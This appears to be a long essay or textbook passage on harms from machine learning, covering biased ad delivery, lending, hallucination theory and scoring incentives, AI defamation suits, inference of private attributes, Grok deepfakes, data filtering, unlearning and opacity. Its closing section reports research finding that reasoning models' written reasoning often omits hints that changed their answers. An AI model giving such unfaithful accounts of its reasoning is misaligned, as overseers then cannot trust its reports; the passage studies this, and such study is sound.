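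Those predictions may well have been accurate on average. An uneven audience for a job ad also isn't necessarily unfair if men and women differ in their qualifications for the job. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann accounted for this by comparing ads for pairs of jobs that require similar qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. Facebook's delivery was still skewed by gender. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, which suggests that a platform can avoid it.

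A qualified woman misses these job advertisements on Facebook because reaching her costs too much or because other women have shown less interest, and correcting the click records would not help her. Facebook could instead change the objective of its delivery system, for example by requiring job advertisements to reach men and women in similar proportions. Its parent company, Meta, agreed to change how it delivers housing advertisements when it settled a US government lawsuit. The settlement also brought a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum according to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025).

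### Whether bias is always a data problem

Some researchers have attributed bias in machine learning almost entirely to data. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote in 2020 that machine learning systems are biased when their data are biased. This view appeals to developers because it implies that the model is neutral and that better data would solve the problem.

In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, machine learning researcher Sara Hooker (2021) disputed the view that a model's bias comes only from its data. Her best evidence concerns *pruning*, in which developers remove many of a model's parameters so that it will run on a cheaper device. Pruned models can keep almost all of their overall accuracy, but the errors they add disproportionately affect the kinds of examples that were rare in training. The full and pruned models learned from the same data, so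 the data alone cannot explain the difference.

LeCun's side can reasonably answer that the data were still at fault, because the group suffered from being rare in the dataset and a balanced one might have protected it. Hooker replies that developers often cannot balance a dataset, because they would have to label every trait that might matter and know in advance which groups the model will perform poorly on. In a large collection of images or text, some combinations of traits will always be rare.

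The harm from the pruned model is best described as having two causes, either of which a developer could address. The model therefore shows that design matters, but not that design alone can cause harm. The advertising experiments are better evidence that it can, because women were not rare among Facebook's users, and more records of their clicks would not have lowered the price of showing them ads.

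Gillis also found that the choice of model affects how differently a lender treats people. She compared a simple formula that used four facts about each loan with a more flexible model that used every variable except race. The flexible model's risk predictions, and therefore its prices, varied much more between borrowers. Because the two models differed in both the facts and the method they used, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. Still, it shows that two lenders with access to the same accurate records could charge the same borrower quite different amounts.

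### Acting on the results of past injustice

Deborah Hellman, a legal philosopher, argues that using accurate data can itself be a wrong. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* she proposes that we have a reason not to do something if it would compound an earlier injustice. One of her examples, from earlier work, is an insurer that charges a woman more because her partner beats her. She is more likely to need medical care or to die, so the higher price accurately reflects her risk. But the insurer is using a wrong done to her as its reason for making her worse off.

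The same argument could apply to the lender. Suppose many people in group B have irregular incomes because employers have kept them out of steady jobs. The lender correctly predicts that people with irregular incomes repay less often, and refuses to lend to them. Because employers treated them unjustly, these people now cannot borrow either. The principle would not cover a borrower who chose irregular work, even one in the same group with the same predicted risk.

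Many people would reply that society is at fault, not the prediction. Cowgill and Tucker write that some problems blamed on algorithms are consequences of accurate prediction and "reflect larger social problems". The lender did not keep anybody out of steady work, and approving loans will not open those jobs. Lending to people who are likely to default can also harm them, and if the lender approved everybody, most of the additional defaulters would come from group B.

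Gillis notes that if a lender must charge people with different risks the same price, safer borrowers subsidise riskier ones. Some of those safer borrowers will be poor, and some will have suffered injustices that don't show in their credit records. A government could spread the cost more fairly through taxes.

Accurate predictions can help disadvantaged borrowers too. Gillis cites an analysis in which Upstart, a lender that uses machine learning, reported that its own model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional model would have, at average interest rates 16 per cent lower. Other research she cites predicts that machine learning would slightly narrow racial gaps in loan approvals but widen them in interest rates.

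Hellman can accept much of this. She claims only that compounding an injustice counts against a decision, so a strong enough reason, such as the harm of a likely default, can outweigh it. This limited claim also withstands the objection that past injustice has affected almost every fact about a person's finances to some degree. But it gives lenders little guidance, because it includes no method for deciding how much weight the injustice should have or for tracing it in an individual case.

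The disagreement is about whether people who did not cause an injustice can still be wrong to add to it. The first wrong occurred in society, which is a good reason to want governments and employers to put it right, but it does not follow that the lender's refusal is harmless. A prediction that someone has an 80 per cent chance of repaying may be faultless, but the lender chose to refuse everyone below 90 per cent.

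A lender's refusal can also help create the risk that the lender gives as its reason, so the lender cannot always separate its own conduct from the state of society. A refused applicant may take a more expensive loan and default because of the higher interest. That default makes the original prediction look right and adds another accurate record of default to the data. Cowgill and Tucker acknowledge that perfectly accurate predictions can become self-fulfilling in this way.

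## Why do generative models produce harmful content that was not in their data?

A generative model composes text or images, so its output can contain something that appears nowhere in its training data. A lender's model, by contrast, can only return a number, and the harm comes from what the lender does with it. A generative model can invent a criminal record for a real person, work out where an anonymous writer lives, or combine two innocent concepts into an abusive image. A developer could collect accurate data lawfully and still build a model that does all of this, so these are mostly output harms.

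### How accurate text leads to false statements

Some hallucinations repeat falsehoods from the model's training text, and those are data-flaw harms. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) showed that removing every such falsehood would not prevent all hallucinations, because for statistical reasons even a model trained on perfectly accurate text would make some things up.

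Their proof connects generating true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test made up half of true statements from the training text and half of plausible falsehoods chosen at random. A language model gives every statement a probability, so anyone can use it to take this test. If there are E plausible falsehoods, the model accepts any statement whose probability is above 1/E and rejects the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove that

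h ≥ 2c − V/E − δ

where h is the chance that a statement the model generates is false, c is the share of the test that it gets wrong, and V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is small if the model is well calibrated, which here means that it generates the statements it accepts about as often as they occur in the training text. Training pushes δ towards zero, because a model that produced those statements too often or too rarely could improve its predictions by rescaling their probabilities.

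The factor of two comes from tracing each mistake on the test to what the model generates. A falsehood that the model accepts makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much. True statements that the model rejects lead to falsehoods less directly. Suppose these account for 10 per cent of the training text, and therefore 5 per cent of the test. About 10 per cent of a calibrated model's output must then be statements with probabilities of 1/E or less. The V true statements can make up at most V/E of the output, so the rest of that 10 per cent must be falsehoods.

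For example, if someone's birthday is missing from the training text, the model can do no better than give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Because 364 of the dates are wrong, the threshold for accepting a date is 1/364, and the model rejects them all. It rejects the true date along with the false ones, so c is one half. With V equal to 1 and δ equal to 0, the formula implies that at least 99.7 per cent of the model's answers will be false. A model picking a date at random would be wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

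A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors. But it would be very bad at predicting text in which people state birthdays outright, so training on that text moves the model away from that reply.

To estimate how many facts are missing, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, roughly a fifth of her future sightings will probably be of species new to her. In the same way, if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a newly trained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The full version, for facts that follow no pattern, is

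h ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training statements whose fact appears once and N is the number of statements. This bound holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent. For 100 million statements about birthdays, with s at 20 per cent and perfect calibration, it gives a minimum error rate of 18 per cent. Country capitals appear in the training text over and over, so s is close to zero and the formula sets no minimum. Models rarely get them wrong.

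The theorem is more useful for identifying which facts are at risk than for predicting a chatbot's error rate. It treats each fact as random and independent of the others. An earlier version, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), was also sensitive to its assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of its bound on the hallucination rate becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough, unless one also assumes something about how probable the unseen statements are.

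Hallucination has causes besides missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered two or three. The model reads text as tokens instead of letters, so it is badly suited to counting letters. A related model that spells the word out first answers correctly. Models have also invented many references to books and articles, although published work usually appears on several web pages and should be easy to learn.

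### Why models keep guessing

The theorem applies to a model that has completed only its first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models don't have to hallucinate, contrary to a popular claim, because a system could answer from a fixed database, do sums with a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. Developers can therefore train a model to abstain. To explain why models still guess, Kalai and colleagues look at how developers score them.

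Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so they reward guessing. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 500 of 1,000 questions. One answers "I don't know" to the rest and scores 50 per cent. The other guesses, gets a fifth of its guesses right and scores 60 per cent, but gives 400 wrong answers. A developer choosing by score would release the second model.

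Taking away L points for each wrong answer changes this. A guess that has probability p of being right is then worth

p − (1 − p)L

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table shows what a guess is worth on average, compared with zero for "I don't know".

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 point | Lose 3 points | Lose 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
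| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment on how such scoring affects attempts to reduce hallucinations. Four leading models answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28 to 9 per cent of the questions, but its correct answers also fell, from 71 to 61 per cent, so the more reliable version would score lower on an ordinary leaderboard.

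They then told the models how each answer would be scored. Under these "open rubrics", the checked versions outscored the unchecked ones at every penalty, but at zero penalty the second step picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining, so that result concerns a somewhat different remedy. With penalties of three or nine points, all four unchecked models scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

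Changing the tests would work only if developers also changed what they train models to do. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely damaging performance, especially in larger models. Kalai and colleagues concede that no single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. A wrong guess about an acronym does much less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry, and users seldom say how sure they want a model to be.

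In results from autumn 2026, models differed widely in their "hallucination rate" on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 4 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 59 per cent and its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

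These figures measure how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, so they do not mean that 59 per cent of Astra's answers are false. A model that answered 80 of 100 questions correctly and guessed on 59 per cent of the other 20 would give about 12 wrong answers. One that answered 40 correctly and guessed on 4 per cent of the other 60 would give about two, but would leave far more questions unanswered.

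Knowledge alone cannot explain the differences in rates. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest rates at 8 per cent, while Astra was among the best at recalling facts. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 4 per cent at medium reasoning effort but 11 per cent at high effort (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Since only the setting changed, the gap cannot come from the training data. A company can also lower its rate quickly. On an earlier version of the test, OpenAI's rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra without any loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

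### A life sentence that nobody received

Letting a model search the web gives it some of the facts it lacks, and several studies have found that this reduces hallucination. But searching doesn't remove the reward for guessing when the search finds nothing useful. A model can also misread what it finds, which may be what happened to James Keene.

Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google for defamation over AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 Google described him as serving life without parole and attributed this to Wikipedia, although the article did not say this. Google later added that he had murdered three women, according to the complaint. He says false statements kept appearing until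 at least late September 2026, even after he told the company it was wrong.

That month a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case go ahead. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026, and Google had not answered it when Bot Mutiny reported on it the next day. No court has decided whether his allegations are true.

One of the statements was that Keene was in a prison in Butner, North Carolina. Larry Hall, the convicted kidnapper whom Keene befriended in prison to help the FBI, has been serving a life sentence there. Many articles discuss both men, so the software may have attached true facts about Hall to Keene's name. If so, the summary would be false even if every article was accurate. Correcting the training data would not help Keene, and there may be no false web page he could ask anyone to take down.

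Google is also defending a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI tools, which it failed to end in July 2026 (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). A public figure in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This is difficult because nobody at Google wrote the statement or read it before the user did. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's unusual theory of how to prove actual malice.

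A Munich court treated AI Overviews as Google's own words and held the company liable for false claims in them, according to Stanciuc's *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (2026). Google challenged the ruling in June, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

### Private facts that nobody disclosed

A model can also harm someone with a true statement. People reveal more than they intend when they write, and a language model has learned enough about the world to infer private facts about them from those clues, even if its training data contained nothing about them.

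Suppose 2 per cent of the members of an online forum live in Melbourne. One member never names a city but writes two public posts that hint at one. In the first, the member complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre used at many junctions in Melbourne. If people there are 100 times as likely as other members to write that, the odds that the member lives in Melbourne rise from 2:98 to 200:98, a probability of 67 per cent. The second post mentions a public holiday for a football final, which Melburnians are ten times as likely as other members to mention. If the two clues are independent, the probability rises to 95 per cent.

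In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested whether language models could infer personal details from what people write. For example, a commuter's mention of a "hook turn" suggests that they live in Melbourne. The researchers gave models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight attributes, such as the writer's location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95 per cent of the time. The researchers estimated that using the model cost a hundredth as much as paying people to do the same work. Removing obvious personal details with a commercial anonymisation tool did not prevent the inferences, because many of the clues were in ordinary phrases.

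Staab and colleagues did not know the writers, so they judged the model's answers against labels from human readers, who could also search the web. The experiment shows that a model can match a careful reader, but it doesn't show that a model can find what no reader could. The low cost is still a serious change because, while a stalker might spend an evening on one person's posts, few people could afford to have someone read the posts of a million strangers.

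Batuhan Tömekçe and colleagues extended the result to images in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024). They found that models could infer personal attributes from photographs posted online with up to 77.6 per cent accuracy. More capable models did better, which suggests that the risk has grown since. The same ability can also help protect privacy. Staab and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models could find and rewrite revealing phrases more effectively than existing anonymisation tools.

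Solove's complaint that privacy law concentrates on collection applies strongly here, since the forum member chose to publish both posts. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a remedy in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). Their right would cover "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate and statistically reliable. The person affected could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

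This would have helped the lender's applicants, because it requires a justification for the conclusion as well as for the data behind it. It would help the forum member much less. Somebody who asks a chatbot where she lives makes no formal decision about her, and European data protection law does not apply to purely personal activities. The inference may also be entirely reasonable and still harm her, because a stranger now knows where she lives.

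### Ordinary concepts in an abusive image

Image models can produce pictures unlike any in their training data because they learn concepts separately and can combine them. In 2021 OpenAI showed that its DALL-E model could draw an armchair in the shape of an avocado. The model had learned what armchairs and avocados look like from captioned pictures, and it combined the two in response to the prompt.

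In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Maya Okawa and colleagues trained a small image model on simple objects that varied in shape, colour and size, leaving some combinations out of the training data. The model learned to draw the missing combinations anyway, but only after it had mastered each feature, because one wrong feature makes the whole picture wrong. If a model gets each of three features right half the time, independently of the others, it will produce the correct combination only 12.5 per cent of the time. If it gets each feature right 95 per cent of the time, it will succeed 86 per cent of the time.

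Image models are useful because they can recombine elements of their training images, and nobody could photograph every combination that people might ask for. A thousand subjects and a thousand settings make a million pairs, so a developer could check every training image of those subjects and settings without seeing most of what the model can draw.

The same ability can produce sexual images of real people and of children. In their 2024 safety principles, which several large developers adopted, the child-protection organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human warned that some models can combine adult sexual content with innocent pictures of children to create abuse material. Removing known abuse images from a dataset, as LAION did, is necessary for other reasons but does not take away this ability.

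The most prominent case involved Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could post a photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that ordinary photos were enough, and that the people targeted included politicians and reportedly minors. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more, an estimate that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample.

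Grok is only partly an example of recombination, because the user supplied the victim's likeness as input and the model generated the rest. xAI also faces accusations that it trained Grok on abuse images. If it did, that was a collection harm, and the images may also have made Grok's outputs worse. But a model trained without such images could probably have made many of the same pictures, and the people in them would have suffered the same harm.

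Weak safeguards are a more direct explanation. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The EU's Digital Services Act required X to assess the risks of its service, but none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk.

Regulators responded quickly at first. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, and the European Commission began an investigation under the Digital Services Act. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, also opened one. It can fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). xAI promised to restrict such images, but an investigation in June found that Grok still hosted sexualised deepfakes of famous women,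 as IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports.

Enforcement has taken longer. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes, and in October it published an update on its Grok investigation. The Commission had still not decided its own case in early December, when an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce the existing one. But the ban targets what a tool produces, so a company could not defend itself by showing its training data were clean.

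### Whether removing data prevents these outputs

The best evidence for removing data comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues. They wanted to build an open-weight model that could not help anyone make a biological weapon. Users can often undo such a model's training to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it, so O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the training text. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the total computation.

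The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and about as well as before on unrelated subjects. Their performance on dangerous biology stayed low through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards added after training failed far sooner. But when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it.

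Filtering suits this problem because the dangerous knowledge is specialised and appears in relatively few documents. A larger model might still use general science to infer some of the missing knowledge, which the experiment could not test. Filtering would be much harder to apply to an image generator. Stability AI removed most sexual images from the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, but users complained that the model had become worse at drawing people, and others kept using earlier versions. Subliminal learning shows that a filter may also miss harmful data with no visible sign of the harm. A dataset filter could not have removed the photographs that people gave Grok, because they were not in the dataset.

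If a developer has already trained the model, they can instead use *machine unlearning*, which changes the model so that it behaves as though it had never trained on selected examples. The only sure way to do this is to retrain the model without them, so researchers have developed methods that need less computation and adjust the existing parameters.

A. Feder Cooper and colleagues argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that people expect unlearning both to remove the effect of particular examples from a model's parameters and to suppress certain outputs. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. A filter can keep a memorised song out of the model's output without removing it from the parameters. A developer could remove every document that says a woman has diabetes, and the model could still infer it from a prompt that mentions her insulin.

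Unlearning methods may not remove much of the knowledge they target. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Jakub Łucki and colleagues (2024) examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge. In one case, fine-tuning on just ten unrelated examples restored most of it. Those examples could not have taught the model dangerous biology, so the knowledge must still have been there. Giving such knowledge to the models in *Deep Ignorance* was much harder because they had never learned it.

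| Remedy | Hallucination | Inference | Recombination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting false training text | Removes only learned falsehoods | Little effect | Little effect |
| Filtering a subject out before training | May leave more gaps to guess at | Little effect, as general knowledge is enough | Works if it removes a necessary concept that users cannot supply |
| Unlearning selected examples | May leave more gaps to guess at | Little effect | Little effect unless the whole concept goes |
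| Training the model to abstain or refuse | Works well if the model can tell when it is unsure | Helps with obvious requests | Helps until someone gets round it |
| Checking prompts and outputs | Needs a reliable source of facts | Hard, as the request may look innocent | Helps if the checker recognises the image |

Removing data can make hallucination worse. If Keene asked Google to delete everything its model had learned about him and Google did so, the model would have fewer facts to draw on and might invent more, unless it had also learned to decline to answer. The same could happen to anyone who uses data protection law to have accurate information about themselves removed.

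Suppressing outputs can help a person in Keene's position, but it is a crude remedy. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped in the middle of a reply when it was about to print certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT generated a false claim that he had been to prison for bribery, when he had in fact helped to expose it. The block kept ChatGPT from repeating the false claim, but it also prevented accurate answers about what he had done and affected everyone else named Brian Hood.

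## Why is it hard to find out how a learned system decides?

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three causes of opacity, any of which could prevent a refused loan applicant from learning why she was refused. The lender may keep its model secret. If the lender shows her the model, she may lack the training to read it. Even an expert who can read every number in the model may be unable to explain the refusal in terms a person could follow. Burrell attributes this last difficulty to a mismatch between the way a computer optimises over many variables at once and the way people reason.

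Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, build on Burrell's list. They note that secrecy and lack of expertise are not unique to machine learning, since a bank manager can also refuse to give reasons. Learned models differ in that they can be *inscrutable*, meaning that their rules are too complex and interdependent for anyone to grasp. People understand a rule, in a minimal sense, if they can work out in their heads what it would do with a given applicant. That is easy when the rule uses few facts, each extra £1,000 of income adds the same amount to the score, more income never lowers the score, and small changes never cause sudden jumps. A learned model may have none of these properties.

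A rule can also be easy to state but make no intuitive sense, which Selbst and Barocas call *nonintuitive*. They quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm's prediction that marketers will know which shoes to advertise to people from the fruit they eat for breakfast. People could apply that rule without anyone knowing why it works, so they would struggle to judge whether it was sound or fair. Simplifying an inscrutable model would not help with this. Insisting on causes instead of correlations would not help either, because the real causes of human behaviour can be just as strange.

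### Two secret scores

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the risk tool that ProPublica examined in Florida, rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned this when ruling out probation. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the scores because Northpointe treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret.

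The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), rejected Loomis's appeal. It reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as how many times police had arrested him, and could argue that other information showed the score was wrong. But the court said the score must not decide whether an offender can safely stay in the community, and it required reports to warn judges about the secrecy and about possible racial disparities. The sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

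Loomis could have found a wrong arrest count by checking the answers, but he could not have found out whether the tool gave arrests an unreasonable weight. He could not tell whether 12 arrests had raised his score slightly or enormously. An expert who testified for him said that even the judge did not know which population the tool had compared Loomis with.

Teachers in Houston had more success in court. Their school district rated them partly by the growth in their pupils' test scores, using software from a company called SAS, and aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of those it rated ineffective. SAS would not show its algorithm to the teachers or the district, and the district never checked the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the teachers pursue their claim that this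 denied them a fair procedure, because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could lead to them losing their jobs. It dismissed their other claims, including one that the scoring was irrational. The district settled later that year and agreed not to use the evaluation method (American School & University, *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*).

Disclosure would have ended the secrecy in both cases, but the Houston teachers would have needed more than the code to check their scores. Each score compared a teacher's pupils with others across the state, so nobody could verify one score without the data behind the rest. Correcting one teacher's records required rerunning the whole district's analysis, which could change every other teacher's score. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than a teacher could and still failed to reproduce the scores. However,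 SAS had withheld so much that this failure does not show what full disclosure would have achieved.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B is an open-weight large language model, so engineers can download the 70 billion numbers that make it up. Many engineers know how such a model works in general, but they cannot tell from those numbers why it gave a particular answer.

### Many models that fit the same data

Even someone with the lender's complete training data may not be able to work out how its model decides, because many different rules may fit the data equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process *underspecified* if it could produce many models that do equally well on test records set aside from the same source as the training data. They found that such models can behave very differently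 in real use, and that even the random numbers at the start of training can determine which one a developer gets.

Suppose the lender's past borrowers were of only two types. There were 700 with steady incomes who had lived at the same address for years, and 95 per cent of them repaid. The other 300 had irregular incomes and had moved recently, and 80 per cent of them repaid. The lender fits the formula

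predicted repayment rate = 80 + a × (steady income) + b × (settled address)

where each fact counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if not. Any a and b that add up to 15 fit these records equally well. Model 1 has a = 15 and b = 0, so it relies entirely on income. Model 2 has a = 0 and b = 15, so it relies entirely on address. They make identical predictions for every past borrower, and no test on those records can separate them.

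The next 1,000 applicants include some people with a steady income but a new address, and some with an unsteady income but a long-standing address. The lender still refuses anyone below 90 per cent.

| New applicants | Number | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, settled address | 600 | 95%, approved | 95%, approved |
| Steady income, moved recently | 100 | 95%, approved | 80%, refused |
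| Irregular income, settled address | 100 | 80%, refused | 95%, approved |
| Irregular income, moved recently | 200 | 80%, refused | 80%, refused |

Each model leads to 300 refusals, but only 200 people are refused under both. Another 100 are refused only under the first model, and a different 100 only under the second. If 88 per cent of each of these groups of 100 would repay, the models are equally accurate on the new applicants too. Even if the lender published all its training data, a refused applicant could not work out from it which model the lender had used.

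Records of people in the middle rows would fill the gap in this data and break the tie. But real lenders use dozens or hundreds of facts, and no dataset covers every combination of them.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how often similarly accurate models disagree about medical images. For each of 20 combinations of dataset and model design, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. Statistical tests could tell almost none of them apart from the most accurate model in their set. Yet the share of cases in which the diagnosis depended on the choice of model ranged from 1.2 per cent for one set of blood cell models to 50 per cent for one set of breast ultrasound models.

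The 50 per cent figure overstates the typical risk, because a case counts even if only one model in 50 gives a different result from the rest. Accuracy also varied by up to 16 per cent within a set, and a larger test might have shown that some of the models really were worse. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest running several models and sending the cases where their results differ to a doctor.

Models disagreed less in a study of prisoners, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026). The study used records of 17,542 releases from prisons in Catalonia, where a tool called RisCanvi helps staff judge the risk of reoffending. Singh and Castillo built 78 simple models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. On average, two models gave the same prediction for 91 per cent of prisoners. By their formula, agreement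 could be as low as 54 per cent among 78 models that are each wrong about 35 per cent of people. Still, about 30 per cent of prisoners would have received a different prediction from at least one model.

Most of those prisoners were close to the cut-off. Other research, reviewed in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), also found that predictions vary most near the cut-off, and that this variation disproportionately affects minority groups. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest of the 78 scores, so that doubt favours the defendant. Compared with the average single model from their first stage, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43 to 28 per cent, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 per cent. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes the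 more modest step of giving organisations that use a system enough information to judge whether its output for a particular person is reliable.

### What an explanation of one decision adds

Even if nobody can grasp the whole model, an explanation of a single decision may still be useful. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) points out that a developer may want the explanation to show whether the system works as intended, while the person affected by the decision may want to learn what to do differently next time.

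*Feature-attribution* methods give each fact in the run-time input a score for how far it pushed the output up or down. One popular method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's form, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. Another, SHAP, uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members according to their contributions.

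Different methods can give different scores for the same decision. Suppose a model predicts 95 per cent for applicants who have both a steady income and a settled address, and 80 per cent for everyone else. The lender refuses a woman who has neither. The simplest method changes one fact at a time. Giving her either a steady income or a settled address leaves the prediction at 80 per cent, so both facts score zero.

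The Shapley method starts from a comparison applicant, here someone with both advantages and a prediction of 95, and replaces that applicant's facts with the woman's one at a time. The first replacement lowers the prediction by 15 points, whichever fact it is, and the second makes no difference. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each fact a score of −7.5. If the comparison applicant had only a steady income, both scores would again be zero.

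Both methods describe the model correctly, but they measure different things. The woman can't learn from either set of scores that she would need to change both facts to get the loan. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues reported in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that popular methods often disagree in practice, and that their users have no principled way to choose between them. A lender could therefore pick whichever method makes its decision look best.

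Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explanation aims to help people assess whether an automated decision was justified. A list of scores showing how much each factor affected the decision only partly helps. If it shows that breakfast fruit lowered someone's credit score by 12 points, the applicant knows what happened but not whether it was reasonable. Selbst and Barocas think judging that often requires records of how the developers built the model, including the alternatives they rejected.

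An attribution also describes only one model. In the Catalan study, the 78 models differed considerably in how they weighted the same facts, though their predictions mostly agreed. Two of those models could therefore give a prisoner the same result for different reasons.

### Whether stated reasoning reveals what changed an answer

A language model can explain its answers in words, and many newer models write out a long passage of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

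In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly caused the switch, so they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39 per cent.

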